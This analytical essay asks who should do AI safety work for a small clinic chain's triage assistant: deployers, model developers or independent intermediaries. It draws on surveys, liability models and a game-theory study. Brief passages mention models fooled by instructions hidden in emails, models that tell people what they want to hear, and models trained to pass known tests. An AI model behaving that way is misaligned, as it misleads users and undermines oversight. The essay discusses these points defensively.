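Fourteen of the 18 interviewees described testing their models, but their methods varied widely. One picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers looked safe, while others combined automatic scores with human review. Only five described studying information about the model, such as research papers or test results, before building on it. Eight relied on the companies that supplied their models to follow good safety practice. This is reasonable up to a point, since no small firm could repeat all of OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI cannot test the products that firms build on its models if it has never seen them.

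The survey respondents agreed most strongly that a shortage of people and poor documentation stood in their way, and both scored 4.26 out of 5. Gaps in technical knowledge scored 4.21, and a lack of money and time scored 4.00. They agreed least, at 3.72, that safety measures made their products perform worse. The developers mostly seem to have wanted to do this work but lacked the means, much as Szulanski found inside large companies.

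These developers were probably not typical. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face and interviewed 13 of them. They found the other five interviewees through their own contacts. People who volunteer an hour to discuss their AI work may well care more about safety than those who do not reply. The survey respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and described their own experience. The researchers rejected 42 of the 128 they recruited, and about half of the remaining 86 had built five or fewer AI products. Many of the participants also fine-tuned models themselves, which gave them more reason to worry about training data than a firm that rents access to Claude would have. All of them built software, so their answers cannot show how a clinic that only buys it would cope.

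### Advice that the reader cannot interpret

Some advice is hard to follow because its terms have no agreed meaning. One of Gao's interviewees worked under a rule against using any "untrusted third-party library", meaning code from an outside source. Nobody had defined "untrusted", so the developers sometimes had to decide for themselves. Another interviewee complained, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." A clinic told to keep "appropriate human oversight" also has to decide what "appropriate" means, and may be less aware that the term is undefined.

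The manager who reads about "minimised presentations" could get help from her nurses if someone translated the phrase as "people who say it's probably nothing". Any experienced nurse would recognise those patients. The translation would take a minute, but it has to come from someone who understands both the model and the patients. The software firm may have nobody who has worked in a clinic, and the clinics may have nobody who has worked with a model.

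A reader can also understand a warning without knowing which other cases it covers. If nobody, including the developer, knows why the model underrates patients who play down their symptoms, the clinics cannot tell whether it will also underrate those who joke about their symptoms or write in a second language. Better writing would not remove this uncertainty about causes, which came second in Szulanski's results.

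Wealthier organisations have trouble understanding their AI too. In a 2024 survey by two UK financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The regulators attributed this largely to models from outside suppliers, which firms understood less well than models they had built themselves. The firms assessed themselves, and some that claimed complete understanding may have overstated it. The survey also predates most of today's AI agents, whose behaviour is harder to explain than that of a program that scores loan applications.

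### Nobody free to do the work

In Gao's survey, 83% of respondents agreed that a lack of people made safety harder, and 74% that a lack of money and time did. The interviews suggest how these shortages affect practice. One developer whose product used sensitive customer data took any doubts to the company's legal and compliance teams, and stopped if they said no. Another, on a small team, had no formal rule for protecting sensitive data, only a verbal agreement that devices containing it would not leave the office. The clinics' software firm, with six employees, would probably have no one who could recognise a legal question.

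Safety work that takes little time can still be hard to staff. A hospital group could easily spare a nurse for ten hours a month to recheck rankings. In a small chain with an unfilled nursing post, those hours would come out of appointments, and patients would notice the longer wait long before any improvement in the rankings.

The problem is acute in rural hospitals. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published studies, found few projects that had gone beyond designing and developing a model. Several of those studies reported a lack of technical infrastructure and of staff to train and validate AI. Lack of funding was another common barrier.

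Public bodies have bigger budgets than a clinic, but they also struggle to find people with the right skills. When the UK's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023, 70% said a lack of skills was a barrier to adopting AI. A department without skilled staff will find it hard to question a supplier's claims before it signs a contract.

Outside experts can fill the skills gap for a time. According to CIO Dive, Gartner expects that seven in ten enterprises will have to abandon AI agent projects led by suppliers' engineers because of the potential cost and a lack of in-house skills to maintain them. This is a forecast, and Gartner sells advice on such decisions.

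### Tests on other people's patients

A model can do well in its developer's tests and badly in a particular hospital, because the patients are different or the staff record things differently. The best-known example comes from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, whose model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an outside evaluation scored the model at 0.63, far below the performance Epic had advertised. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has sepsis above one who does not, so random guessing would score 0.5. A hospital that trusted the advertised figure would have learned of the problem only by testing the model on its own patients or reading about someone else's test.

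Many American hospitals do run such tests on models that predict, for example, which patients will deteriorate or miss an appointment. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI with their electronic records in 2024, 82% had checked the accuracy of at least some of their models on their own data, and 71% had checked all or most, according to ONC, the US government's health IT office. Fewer, 57%, had checked all or most of their models for bias. The respondent was usually the person who knew most about IT at the hospital, yet 15% did not know how many models had been checked for accuracy.

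Hospitals varied widely around the average. In multi-hospital systems, 76% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Part of the difference may arise because the survey counted tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A group with 20 hospitals can test a model once and let all 20 answer yes, although the results may not hold at its smallest site. An independent hospital has to do the testing itself. The clinics are more like the independent hospitals, and are even smaller.

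Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey but also counted hospitals whose predictive models were separate from their record systems. In this wider group, 65.6% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 52.9% for bias. Almost a third (32.6%) did not test most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after introducing them. About half of all hospitals answered the survey, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the rest. They could not check how thorough each test was, so brief and thorough tests may have counted equally.

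These figures concern predictive models, and hospitals have since taken up generative AI quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% in 2024. Part of the rise is due to a broader survey question, because the 2024 figure covered only tools built into the electronic record. Use of those tools still almost doubled, to 61%. Among hospitals that used generative AI, 85% got at least some of it from third-party developers. Across all hospitals, 32% had a chatbot for patients.

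Richwine and colleagues measured adoption, not testing, and hospitals may test chatbots less often than they test sepsis models. A hospital can compare sepsis scores with a list of the patients who developed sepsis, but a chatbot's answers can be wrong in many ways, and somebody has to read them to find the errors. Some hospitals also started using generative AI before they had much practice at testing models. Everson and colleagues found that 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models were already using generative AI in 2024.

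Neither money nor skill can fully overcome a further obstacle. The clinics see too few urgent cases to notice a new fault on their own, and this also makes testing slow. Suppose they want to be 95% confident that the assistant misses fewer than one urgent case in 500. Even if it makes no mistakes at all during the test, they need about 1,500 urgent cases, because a model that missed one in 500 would get through that many without an error only about 5% of the time:

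0.998^1,500 ≈ 0.05

The test would take three years at 500 urgent cases a year. The clinics could settle for ruling out a miss rate of one in 100, which would take about 300 cases, or seven months. They could also pool their results with other chains that use the same assistant, if the patients are reasonably similar.

Testing the assistant on old records would be quicker. The clinics could give it 1,500 past requests from patients who turned out to need urgent care, and count how many it ranked too low. A nurse could prepare the requests in about 50 hours, at two minutes each. But those patients spoke to a receptionist, who probably wrote down "headache, 3 days" and left out the apology that causes the model's mistakes. The assistant could pass this test and still rank the same patients too low when they typed their own messages.

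### A supplier that need not listen

Even if the clinics show that the assistant underrates patients who play down their symptoms, they cannot correct it themselves. The software firm can change the prompt, but only the developer can retrain the model, and neither has to act on a small customer's request. The clinics can have a nurse read every message from such patients, accept the risk or stop using the assistant. Von Hippel's definition of sticky information also covers this situation, since a supplier can make information expensive simply by charging for it.

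Hospitals have the same complaint. In a letter to the US health department, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) said that many AI systems are "black boxes", which makes it harder for hospitals to find flaws in them. It called for developers to keep testing their models, and suggested that regulators could require the makers of AI medical devices to monitor them after sale. It also wanted outside companies that hold patients' data to meet the same privacy and security standards as hospitals. The AHA lobbies for nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, so it has an interest in moving costs to suppliers. Still, if large hospitals feel unable to inspect the systems they buy, a chain of clinics is unlikely to be able to.

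Customers of a powerful supplier can be at least as well informed as those of its competitors. Among hospitals that used the market-leading supplier of electronic records, 80% had tested all or most of their predictive models for accuracy, against 52% of hospitals with other suppliers. ONC's figures do not show whether this is because the leading supplier makes testing easier or because its customers are larger and richer.

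Governments buy on a huge scale, but their departments often buy separately, which limits their power to make demands of suppliers. In March 2025 the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the government had a long way to go in improving how it buys digital technology, and raised concerns about the dominance of a few large suppliers. A department could require local test results in its tender, but it would need someone who knew what a good test looked like.

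Customers of any size have more influence if they can credibly threaten to leave. In practice, companies that use AI models are often slow to switch, even though many send their requests through software that lets engineers change models by editing one line of code.

### When the model changes

In October 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous 12 months, 47% of the respondents' companies had replaced the model in a system already in use while keeping the rest of the application (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*).

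| Among respondents whose companies had replaced a model | Share |
|---|---|
| The change took almost no effort | 13% |
| It took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| It took more than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| The new model performed as well as the old one or better | 55% |
| Performance fell and the company reworked the application, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

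The survey did not cover smaller companies, such as the clinics' software firm. They have less code to change but also fewer people to change it. Respondents also did not explain which parts of their applications they had to rework.

Interviews with engineers suggest some reasons. A team adjusts its prompts, tools and tests to suit one model, and another model may respond to them differently. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told Marshall that executives often assume a newer model will give better results, but that it often does not. Box now tests each model together with the code that gives it instructions and controls its tools. Fine-tuning adds work because it does not carry over to a new model. PayPal, which has changed the model in one application many times, decided to do less fine-tuning partly for this reason.

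VentureBeat asked about performance, but the same reasoning applies to safety. A safety test measures a model together with its prompt, tools and filters, and often the people who check its output. Changing the model can alter how all the other parts work. For example, the old model may have applied the software firm's ban on discussing diagnoses loosely and still told patients with chest pain to call an ambulance. A new model that follows instructions more strictly might offer them an appointment instead. The developer could fairly describe the new model as better at following instructions, but it could not use the system card to warn the clinics about a prompt it had never read.

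A new model can make fewer mistakes and still leave patients worse off. Suppose the old model underrates ten urgent patients a year, eight of whom apologise for bothering the doctor. The nurse has learned to reread such messages, so she catches seven of those eight and one of the other two, and misses two patients in all. The new model underrates only six, but they have nothing obvious in common, so she catches three and misses three. She may learn to recognise the new model's mistakes over time, but probably not before the firm replaces it.

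Filters also need retesting when the model changes. If the firm set its filter's alarm threshold by reading the old model's answers, a new model that phrases things differently could trigger more false alarms or cause the filter to miss more real problems. The new model may also be more or less easily fooled by instructions hidden in an email, and the firm cannot know which without repeating its test attacks.

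Staying with the old model postpones this work only until the developer retires that model. Meanwhile, the firm misses any safety improvements in the new one. Other software in the product also needs updating, and many of its known flaws may still have no fix. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, told Marshall that in a live system he would "probably stick to the existing model". A bank or hospital might well do the same, as long as someone tracks the model's retirement date.

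Repeating a test takes much less work than designing it, if the firm has kept the materials. With the 1,500 old requests, the correct ranking for each and a record of the attacks it has tried, the firm could have a new model's results within hours, and a nurse would need to review only the requests that the old and new models ranked differently. Without these materials, it would have to start again each time. Cohen and Levinthal argued that learning is cumulative, and that a firm that fails to invest in a field early may find it hard to catch up later. A firm that has tested three models will know what to look for in the fourth. The clinics can benefit from this experience only if the firm tells them before the model changes, so they should require advance notice in the contract.

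## Who should do the safety work deployers cannot do

Advance notice of a new model helps the clinics only if somebody then tests it, and nobody on their staff can design the test. They could hire someone who can, or the model's developer could do more of the testing. An independent intermediary, such as an auditor, medical association, public institute or insurer, could also do it for many clinics at once. Each option has defenders, who disagree about who should do the work, whatever the EU's AI Act currently requires.

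### The case for deployers

The harm an AI system does depends heavily on where an organisation uses it. Only the deployer knows that setting well, and it alone decides whether to use the system there, what staff do with its answers and when to switch it off. If organisations should be responsible for what they know and control, deployers should do the safety work and pay for help with whatever they cannot do themselves.

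BSA, a trade association for business software companies, defends a moderate version of this argument in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (2026). It wants each company's duties to fit its role, and considers the deployer generally best placed to arrange human oversight, review output and receive complaints. Jack Solowey applies similar reasoning to finance in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He thinks a broker that uses a generic model can probably prevent breaches of securities law more cheaply than the model's developer.

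The premise about context is well supported. CDT and Data & Society, two American non-profits, told a US government institute that tests of a model often fail to predict the risks of products built on it. For example, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear might be a sign of a manipulative model, but it hardly matters in a product that only sets reminders. Some harms are the same everywhere, however, and *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer on regulation, gives the example of child sexual abuse material. The clinics' problem depends partly on context. The model may underrate apologetic patients wherever it runs, but the consequences are worse where no nurse checks its rankings.

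It is partly true that developers don't know how their customers use their models. BSA (2024) pointed out that even a developer that can see a customer's traffic may not know its purpose. The developer also may not know who that customer's own customers are. But a developer can foresee a type of use without seeing any particular customer. Anthropic's usage policy already covers triage, and OpenAI sells models configured for healthcare. Neither could foresee that receptionists at one chain shorten patients' messages before pasting them in.

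Knowing the context is also of limited use without technical skill. A triage nurse can recognise a badly ranked patient, but she cannot measure how often such errors happen or tell whether the prompt or the model caused them. Reed and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that holding an organisation accountable makes sense only if it has both knowledge and control. A legal duty might push a large hospital group to hire people with the skills it lacks, but this probably wouldn't work for a small chain of clinics, and in either case the new employees could not retrain the model.

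BSA's members have an interest in this dispute. They include OpenAI and Microsoft, according to a letter BSA (2026) sent to the US Senate in July, and both would have less to do if deployers did more. But they also include companies such as Salesforce and Workday, which sell business software and might not want to take on every duty that model developers avoided.

### The case for developers

One view is that developers should do much more of the safety work, especially the parts their customers cannot do, because they understand their models best, can correct a fault once for every customer, and earn money each time someone uses the model. Gabriel Weil, of Touro University, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that liability law could make developers take account of risks to third parties, such as the clinics' patients. A developer's liability would then grow with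 the danger it created.

The most persuasive premise is that the developer can correct a fault once. Suppose the developer could spend $500,000 to stop its model underrating apologetic patients, or 1,000 clinic chains could each pay a nurse $5,000 a year to reread those patients' messages. The chains would together spend $5 million every year. Regulators would also find it easier to check a dozen developers than thousands of clinics. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, which favours giving duties to organisations that inspectors can check.

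But the same correction may not suit everyone. A model that treated every apologetic patient as urgent might help at the clinics. At another chain, where nurses already reread such messages, it might cause a flood of false alarms. The developer could reduce this problem by making the behaviour adjustable, but someone at each chain would then have to choose the setting.

The premise about profit is weaker. Deployers profit from AI too, and a company can profit from a product without knowing how to make it safe in a clinic. Profit is a better reason to make developers pay for safety work than to have them do all of it.

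A common objection is that deployers will become careless if developers are responsible for their mistakes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model. In the model, an expert, such as a physician, decides whether to use an AI system's advice about a risky treatment and whether to spend effort checking it. The AI company decides how much to invest in accuracy, which the physician cannot observe. If she is liable for harm, she has the right incentives to check, but the company has no reason to invest in accuracy that nobody can see. If the company is liable, it invests more and she has less reason to check. She still cares about her patients and her reputation, so in some cases she avoids the AI because she expects that she would not check it properly.

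The best liability rule depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose an operation would harm one patient in five, and the AI gives a sound answer 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. About one in 37 of its "safe" recommendations would be wrong. If it gave sound answers 98% of the time, only about one in 400 would be wrong, and each check by a physician would achieve much less. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the physician liable is better only when it gets her to check and her checks are critical. Once the AI is accurate enough not to need her checks, making the developer liable is better. Improving the AI can also do harm if it leads her to stop checking too early.

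One compromise is to excuse the physician from liability only if she checked the advice. A court would need evidence of the check, and the clinics' records might show that a nurse opened a ranking but not that she thought about it. De Chiara and colleagues also cite Hay and Spier, who found that making only users liable can work well if they can afford the damages and can see how much the manufacturer spends on safety. Trustworthy accuracy figures would therefore weaken the case for developer liability, because the clinics could choose the safer product themselves.

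Developers would probably pass on some of their costs. A $10 million testing programme shared among 100,000 customers would add only $100 each. Damages are harder to spread because they grow with use, and a developer might respond by banning medical uses, much as Google bans products for children. Higher prices could also reduce quality further down the chain. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) explains that firms with thinner margins have less reason to invest in adapting a model, though it studied competition policy, not safety duties. Still, developers will sometimes accept liability to win business. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output.

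### When a rule covers only one company

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study how a safety rule for one company changes what another does. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published the work. In their game, a regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the general-purpose model, the finished product or both. The developer then chooses how safe and how capable to make its model. A firm like the clinics' supplier adapts that model and can make it safer, more capable or both. The two companies share the revenue, and if either withdraws, both earn nothing.

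An early version of the game, which Laufer and colleagues limited to safety, shows the effect most clearly. In the simplest case, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and the cost to each company is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally, each one's profit is

½ × final safety − (safety it adds)²

One example from Laufer and colleagues has a minimum of 0.49 for the product, and another has minimums of 0.5 for the model and 1 for the product. The other rows follow from the same equations.

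| Rule | Developer adds | Firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Product must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Model must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Model must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

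Without a rule, the product's safety reaches 0.50. A minimum of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe, because the developer knows that the firm must make up any shortfall and so adds nothing. The firm then does all the safety work for almost no profit. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, and one just above 0.375 would reduce the product's safety by about a quarter. A stricter rule for the firm alone does raise safety, but it takes away the firm's profit.

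The last rule makes the product twice as safe and both companies richer, and it lets each company rely on the other. They could have agreed to the same terms without a regulator, but the firm moves last and would earn more by breaking its promise and adding only 0.25. The developer can foresee this, so it would not keep its side either.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule that applies only to the firm can backfire in a wide range of such games. The result depends on the firm being able to add whatever safety the developer leaves out. This is plausible for a hate speech filter but less so for the headache problem, because the firm cannot retrain the model. If the developer neglected the problem, the firm might have no acceptable product to sell, and the developer would lose its share of the revenue.

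Revenue in the game also rises with safety, but clinics may not pay more for a safer assistant if they cannot see the difference. If neither company would invest in safety without a rule, even a weak rule could not backfire, because there would be no safety to lose. The proofs also cover only one developer and one firm. A real developer sells the same model to banks and toy makers, and might lose their business if it cut back on safety because of a medical rule. But in one simulation with three kinds of downstream business, all three products became less safe.

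Laufer himself writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law. It also does not show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. But it gives regulators a good reason to ask, before imposing a duty on the software firm, what the developer would stop doing.

### The case for independent intermediaries

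Small deployers lack the skill to test AI, and developers have a conflict of interest because a serious fault can delay a launch or cost them sales. An organisation with the skill and no stake in sales could avoid both problems and spread the cost of its tests over many deployers. Ramakrishnan (2026) makes a related argument about frontier models, whose risks society relies heavily on developers to discover. He considers liability after the event inadequate and in some respects "perverse", and wants government institutions or credibly neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks properly.

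BSA raised the main objections in its 2024 comments, arguing that in-house teams can assess many risks reliably and that giving outsiders open-ended access to a model could create security weaknesses and expose trade secrets. The worry about access is serious for tests that examine a model's inner workings. But a tester only has to send messages to the clinics' assistant to find out whether it underrates apologetic patients. Even a skilled in-house team has the least incentive to look for faults that customers would never notice.

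An outside tester may still know too little about the model. It could measure how often the assistant underrates a patient without learning why, or whether the next version will do the same. It would need advance notice of changes and some information about how the developer trained the model. In return, it could keep test questions secret more convincingly than the developer could. Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* describes a workshop whose participants recommended keeping some questions private so that developers could not train their models to pass.

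Intermediaries can have conflicts of interest too. An auditor may be lenient with a software firm it hopes will hire it again. An insurer that covers hundreds of clinics could spot patterns in their claims and charge careful clinics less, but it learns mainly of harms that lead to claims. *Mapping AI Policy* warns that a system that relies on lawsuits may leave people who cannot afford lawyers without compensation, so an insurer could overlook harm to the poorest patients. A public institute would avoid both problems but would depend on government funding. None of these bodies can correct a faulty model, so they need the power to make the developer act, or at least to publish what they find.

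### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Lawyers and economists often approach such disputes by assigning responsibility for a harm to whoever can prevent it most cheaply and effectively. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, an online essay, illustrates this principle with a steam train that sets fire to crops. If the cheapest precaution is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily, the farmer should perhaps bear most of the loss. The economist Ronald Coase argued that who was held responsible would not affect efficiency if the two sides could bargain freely, because they would agree on the cheapest precaution either way. But the clinics cannot easily bargain with a developer they have never met, so it matters who has the duty.

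People often disagree about who the cheapest avoider is. *Mapping AI Policy* gives the example of a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the information. The paper also quotes the legal scholars Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, who concluded that neither the developer nor the hospital is precisely the cheapest avoider of harm from medical AI.

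The principle is also awkward to apply when preventing a harm requires precautions from two different companies. Laufer objects to asking which single company is best placed to act, because one company's work affects how much the others do. The principle is easier to apply to each task than to each harm. The Berkeley standards profile similarly assigns tasks to whoever has the necessary information and ability, though it puts less emphasis on cost.

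### Five tasks at the clinics

| Task | The case for deployers | The case for developers | The case for intermediaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | The developer does it, because the clinics cannot | The developer does it | The developer does it, and an outside laboratory repeats part of it with secret questions |
| Checking the assistant on the clinics' own patients | The clinics do it with hired help | The developer and the software firm design the test, and the clinics supply records | A medical body designs one test for many clinics |
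| Setting permissions | The clinics decide what the assistant may do | The developer supplies restrictive defaults, which the software firm adjusts | The software firm sets them, and an auditor tries to get round them |
| Monitoring | The clinics review a sample of rankings | The developer and the software firm look for changes across customers | A medical body collects reports of missed cases from every chain |
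| Responding to an incident | The clinics switch off the assistant and call patients | The developer corrects the model and warns customers | An outside investigator finds the cause and warns other clinics |

Defenders of all three positions can agree that the developer should test the model. Even BSA accepts that developers know most about how they designed and trained their models. There should also be little argument about permissions. The software firm might need an hour to remove the assistant's ability to cancel appointments, while an auditor could spend days trying to show that a more complicated safeguard works. The clinics only have to explain which actions would be dangerous.

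The entries in the incident row are all necessary, even though they appear to disagree. Only the clinics can call a patient that afternoon, and only the developer can retrain the model. An investigator becomes useful once the patient is safe, especially if the companies blame one another.

The main dispute is over who should do clinical testing and monitoring. Preparing 1,500 old requests for a test takes 50 hours, but if 40 chains that use the same assistant shared the work, each would spend only 75 minutes. A medical body could combine the requests, remove patients' names and run the test on every new version. This would take far less work than 40 separate tests, but it would not reveal that one chain's receptionists shorten messages. Each chain would still need a small test of its own, preferably with instructions that a nurse could follow without a programmer.

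Monitoring could work much the same way. Clinics learn what happens to their patients, so they could record each urgent case the assistant ranked too low. The medical body could then add up the reports and send the results to the software firm and the developer. The clinics would need little technical skill, but the system would fail if nurses were too busy to record the cases.

The medical body would need funding, and a regulator could reasonably charge developers and software firms a fixed fee because they profit from the assistant. This would also prevent them from choosing their own tester. If the work cost $200,000 a year and the suppliers passed all of it on, each chain would pay $200 with 1,000 chains using the assistant, but $5,000 with only 40. Shared testing would suit popular products best, and a clinic that bought an unusual one would have to pay much more or accept weaker evidence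 that it was safe.
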